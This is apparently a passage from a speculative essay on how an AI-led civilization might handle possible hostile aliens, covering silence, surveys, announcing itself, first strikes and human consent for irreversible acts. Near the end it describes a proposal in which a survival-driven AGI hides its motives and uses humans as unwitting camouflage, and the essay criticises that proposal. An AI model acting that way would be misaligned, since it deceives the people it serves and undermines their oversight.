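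Settling many stars is a civilization's best protection against attack, and strong neighbours may find it however quiet it is. It could therefore concentrate on becoming hard to destroy. After that, hiding would have little value at most, and growth would bring all the benefits that silence gives up.

Competition is another motive for expansion. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 forum post, cites Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that even if a society decides against expanding, splinter groups may launch their own ships once travel is cheap. The majority might then expand just to stop rivals from claiming the resources. This motive seems weaker for an AI civilization than for a human one, because an AI that controlled its civilization's industry could prevent unauthorised launches from home, though not launches by other civilizations.

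The policy is most dangerous at the start, when a civilization is already visible but hasn't spread, and it is hard to correct. The same post suggests that light's limited speed favours either governments that cover a few star systems or simple rules that stay the same for very long periods. A civilization expanding at close to the speed of light would need to set such rules before its first ships left, when it knew least about what was out there. Some writers the post cites also fear that settling space could lead to suffering on an enormous scale.

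Fear of aliens could encourage haste in building a superintelligence. *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* argues that the pace of technology affects our chances against a hostile civilization, so we must weigh the danger of building a misaligned AI against the danger of having weak defences. The danger from misaligned AI is probably much larger. Earth's history suggests that the risk from hunters that attack living planets is at most about 3 in 10 million per century, or 3 in 100 million over ten years. If a ten-year delay lowered the risk of disaster from misaligned AI by even 0.1 percentage points, that reduction would be more than 30,000 times the risk from hunters over the same period.

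Hunters that attack only when they detect technology may be more dangerous, but they would have to pose a risk of about 1 per cent per century for the two sides to balance. Faster AI development would also have to make it possible to stop their attack, and an older civilization might be too far ahead for that.

### Stay quiet while surveying, then decide

A civilization could limit its visibility for a while and study its surroundings before choosing whether to expand openly. It would look for planets with life, waste heat from industry, and worlds that somebody might have attacked. Bostrom suggests, in a discussion of moral uncertainty, that a civilization could keep its options open about how to use resources until it knew more. He doesn't apply this to hiding, but the same reasoning applies.

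Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the galaxy is dangerous, and that immediate expansion has a 10 per cent chance of ending in destruction in a dangerous galaxy and no chance in a safe one. Expanding now therefore carries a 1 per cent risk. Suppose also that a thousand-year survey would recognise a dangerous galaxy 80 per cent of the time, without false alarms, and that the civilization could then halve the risk by spreading more cautiously. The survey lowers the overall risk by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.4 percentage points, while the delay loses 0.0001 per cent of the future.

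The main danger of waiting is that an accident could destroy a civilization that is still in one place. If the risk is one in 100,000 per century, a thousand-year wait adds about 0.01 percentage points, which is a hundred times the loss from delay but only a fortieth of what the survey gains. The civilization could reduce the risk by sending out small, quiet backups.

These figures also suggest that another century of silence is worthwhile only if it is likely to lower the danger of the final decision by more than about one in 100,000. A survey that has found nothing new for a long time will eventually fail this test. Without some such limit, a temporary silence would become permanent, because, as Dhillon points out, nobody can ever rule out watchers.

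An AI might also endanger itself by modeling aliens too closely. *Distant SIs*, a note on AI safety, warns against letting an AI model alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences unless we are extremely confident that it is robust and shares our values. By working out in detail what a hostile superintelligence would do, the AI might end up running something like one inside itself. Counting planets with life or measuring heat with telescopes doesn't require modeling anyone's mind, so an AI could do most of a survey safely and leave out detailed predictions of what a particular alien is thinking.

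DesPardes' *Is the Universe Really a ‘Dark Forest’ Full of Hostile Aliens* reports that Kelly Smith and John Traphagan also advise waiting, in their case after first contact: "First, do nothing".

### Announce oneself

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a forum post from 2025, proposes that humanity announce itself before it builds a superintelligence. A misaligned AI might spread fastest by transmitting a program that takes over any civilization that runs it. Humanity should therefore warn others not to run code or build machines from Earth's transmissions until they have checked that no malicious AI controls the planet. An AI would then have less to gain from a takeover and might be less willing to risk one. The message would also ask recipients to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well.

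The post rejects the dark forest objection for two reasons. Any civilization able to harm us should already have seen signs of life in Earth's atmosphere, and we will probably have a superintelligence before anybody can respond. The first reason is weak because atmospheric oxygen doesn't reveal technology. The second depends on distance. A strike from 50 light-years away could arrive a century after we sent the message, and by then we might have a superintelligence that could defend us, though an older civilization might still be stronger.

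The post suggests aiming a signal at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, to leave a misaligned AI uncertain for as long as possible. Reaching anyone there would be very hard. A square kilometre of antennas could notice Evpatoria's pure tone from at most 1/125 of that distance, so astronomers in Andromeda would need about 16,000 square kilometres, and a tone carries no message. A commenter objected that such a signal wouldn't work, and the reply was that it is meant to influence the AI on Earth, like shouting out of a window when you don't know whether the police are outside. But a superintelligence could work out how unlikely it was that anyone would hear.

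This warning would cause problems for an aligned superintelligence. The post admits that recipients might distrust everything Earth sent afterwards, even if humanity succeeded in building a safe AI. The AI might instead announce itself to gain knowledge or allies, or to reassure a neighbour that would otherwise be frightened by its growth.

The best time to announce is therefore just before secrecy fails. Suppose the civilization's heat is about to become noticeable to a neighbour 50 light-years away. A message timed to arrive with the heat hardly changes the chance of detection, so λR − λH is close to zero and even a small benefit would justify sending it. Sending the same message a century earlier would reveal the civilization's position while it was weaker. In either case, the neighbour has no proof that the message is sincere.

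### Whose values set the loss

The people an aligned superintelligence acts for disagree about how bad extinction would be. For a utilitarian who counts potential lives, extinction would destroy nearly everything of value. Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, the loss on this view is about 40 years from each life. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable with poverty and disease.

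The person-affecting view has different implications if some of us might live for thousands of years. People alive today would then have an enormous amount to lose from extinction, but they could also die of old age before the benefits arrived. Bostrom concludes that someone who holds this view would have to weigh speed against safety, whereas a utilitarian should always choose safety. An aligned superintelligence might remove much of the conflict between speed and safety, because if it could stop ageing, people could wait a thousand years to settle space and still live to benefit. Bostrom's paper doesn't consider a civilization that already has such an AI, so this is an inference.

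People with very different values could agree to a temporary period of quiet. Utilitarians would lose a negligible share of the future by waiting, people with satiable values don't need the extra resources soon, and people who fear that expansion would spread suffering would rather wait. They would disagree about staying small permanently and about growing rapidly. An AI that acts for all of them has good reason to begin with the quiet period and leave the disputed policies for later.

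The AI can improve its estimate of ρD with a better telescope, but it should not treat a value it picks for M as a discovery, because no instrument can measure how much a person should mind losing the distant future.

### What it may do to strangers

In a 2024 draft, Bostrom argues that a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning powerful beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations in a very large universe, or people running a simulation that we live in. They may have norms, and Bostrom argues that we should build a superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen" and respects those norms. He compares our position to that of someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train, who has a moral reason to respect the other passengers' wish to keep the window open even if he is strong enough to shut it.

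Bostrom doesn't say whether a good cosmic citizen would hide. One could infer that it wouldn't broadcast the position of a civilization that had chosen to stay silent, or claim a planetary system where life had already appeared, although a utilitarian calculation that counted only its own people might favour claiming the system. Silence might be a norm that a newcomer should respect, but the evidence for this is weak because an empty galaxy would be just as quiet. If we live in a simulation, we can't hide from the people who run it.

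*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that these conclusions depend on advanced civilizations being rational, able to coordinate, and having stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Some of these preferences must also be binding on us, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The post defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect one another to follow. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination. Liu's hunters dominate in this sense, so their threat may give a civilization a prudent reason to be quiet, but not a moral one.

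The post also reports early tests of whether written principles can change how current AI models think about these questions. Different model families kept distinct tendencies, and the models continued to put humans at the centre. Current models are poor evidence of what a superintelligence would conclude, but the differences between families are a reason not to assume that every AI will work out the same cosmic norms.

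### Is a first strike ever permissible?

Suppose an AI civilization discovers a neighbour. Let p be the chance that the neighbour will destroy it unless it strikes first, and let w be the value the AI places on the neighbour's survival relative to its own civilization's. A strike that always worked would prevent an expected loss of p and cause a loss of w, so its results could justify it only if p were greater than w. If the AI valued both civilizations equally, w would be 1, and it would never strike to save its own, since p can't be greater than 1.

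Most people value their own society above others, so humanity might endorse a lower w. If w were 0.1, the calculation would allow a strike whenever the chance of being destroyed was above 10 per cent. But caring more about one's own family doesn't give anyone the right to kill another family to remove a 10 per cent chance of being killed by them. Many of the victims of a strike, including every child, would have had no part in planning an attack. An AI trying to do what people would endorse on reflection would have to respect moral limits on killing as well as count lives.

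The evidence would almost never be good enough to justify an attack either. Suppose one neighbour in a hundred is preparing to exterminate us, and the AI's test detects all of those but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Only about 17 per cent of the flagged neighbours would be dangerous, so an AI that acted on the test would destroy roughly five peaceful civilizations for every dangerous one.

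People usually accept force in self-defence only against an attack that is under way or about to begin, and only as much force as is necessary. A first strike between stars would be very hard to justify by this standard. If the neighbour is 50 light-years away, any evidence that it is preparing to attack will be at least a century old when the strike lands. Unless the neighbour's members live much longer than humans, many of those killed would have been born after the supposed preparations. The AI could also defend itself without killing anybody, by scattering its settlements, moving its habitats and deflecting projectiles.

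A harder case is a neighbour that has already destroyed several civilizations and is preparing to destroy more. A strike could then save more lives than it takes, even if w is 1. But the AI would need to know who carried out the earlier attacks, and destroying the weapons would be easier to justify than destroying the whole society. This case does not support striking every civilization one finds.

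Bostrom adds that others might judge how we reached a decision as well as the decision itself, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". An AI that decides whether to exterminate a neighbour by calculating a threshold might look dangerous to anyone who could inspect its reasoning, even if it decided to wait. An AI that ruled out first strikes in advance would give them less reason to fear it.

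### Why irreversible steps should wait for consent

The AI could later reverse some parts of its policy. It could stop a telescope survey, raise a limit on energy use or switch on a transmitter that it had kept off. It couldn't recall a powerful message, self-copying probes or a strike, so the reasons for asking people first are much stronger for those actions.

One reason for the AI to get people's approval before it acts is that it may be slightly misaligned without knowing it. Asking first gives people a chance to notice that its plans aren't what they want. Another reason is that the decision depends on M, which people have to settle among themselves. Waiting also loses little, since ten years of public debate is about one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. If others can also send probes or messages, shared approval protects against the unilateralist's curse too.

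Consent doesn't mean much if the AI can talk people into anything. It would need to publish its evidence, present the best case for the policies it opposed, and give people time to get advice from others, including AI systems it doesn't control. It also couldn't get everyone's agreement, because future generations and any civilization that might receive a message can't vote. The voting rule would have to protect their interests, for instance by requiring a large majority for any step that nobody could undo.

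The proposal Dhillon describes conflicts directly with SCOPE. Dhillon acknowledges that it treats human flourishing as a means to the AGI's survival and uses people as camouflage without their knowledge. It therefore risks violating their autonomy and hiding the AGI's true motives from them. The article describes what a survival-driven AI might do and doesn't endorse it. An aligned AI could still limit its visibility to other civilizations, but it would have to explain why to the people living with it.

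Waiting for consent can also go wrong if the pause never ends. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI development. If the leading developer pauses for six months to check its safety measures, its competitors will eventually catch up and the pause will end, but a worldwide moratorium might create institutions and attitudes that keep extending it. A rule of silence could become permanent in the same way, so it should expire on a set date unless people vote to renew it.

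An attack might come with only a few minutes' warning, which could leave no time to vote. People would therefore have to decide in advance which defensive measures the AI could take without asking. Deflecting a projectile would be an obvious one to approve. People might want a much slower procedure for retaliation, since the attacker would still be there after they had taken the time to identify it.
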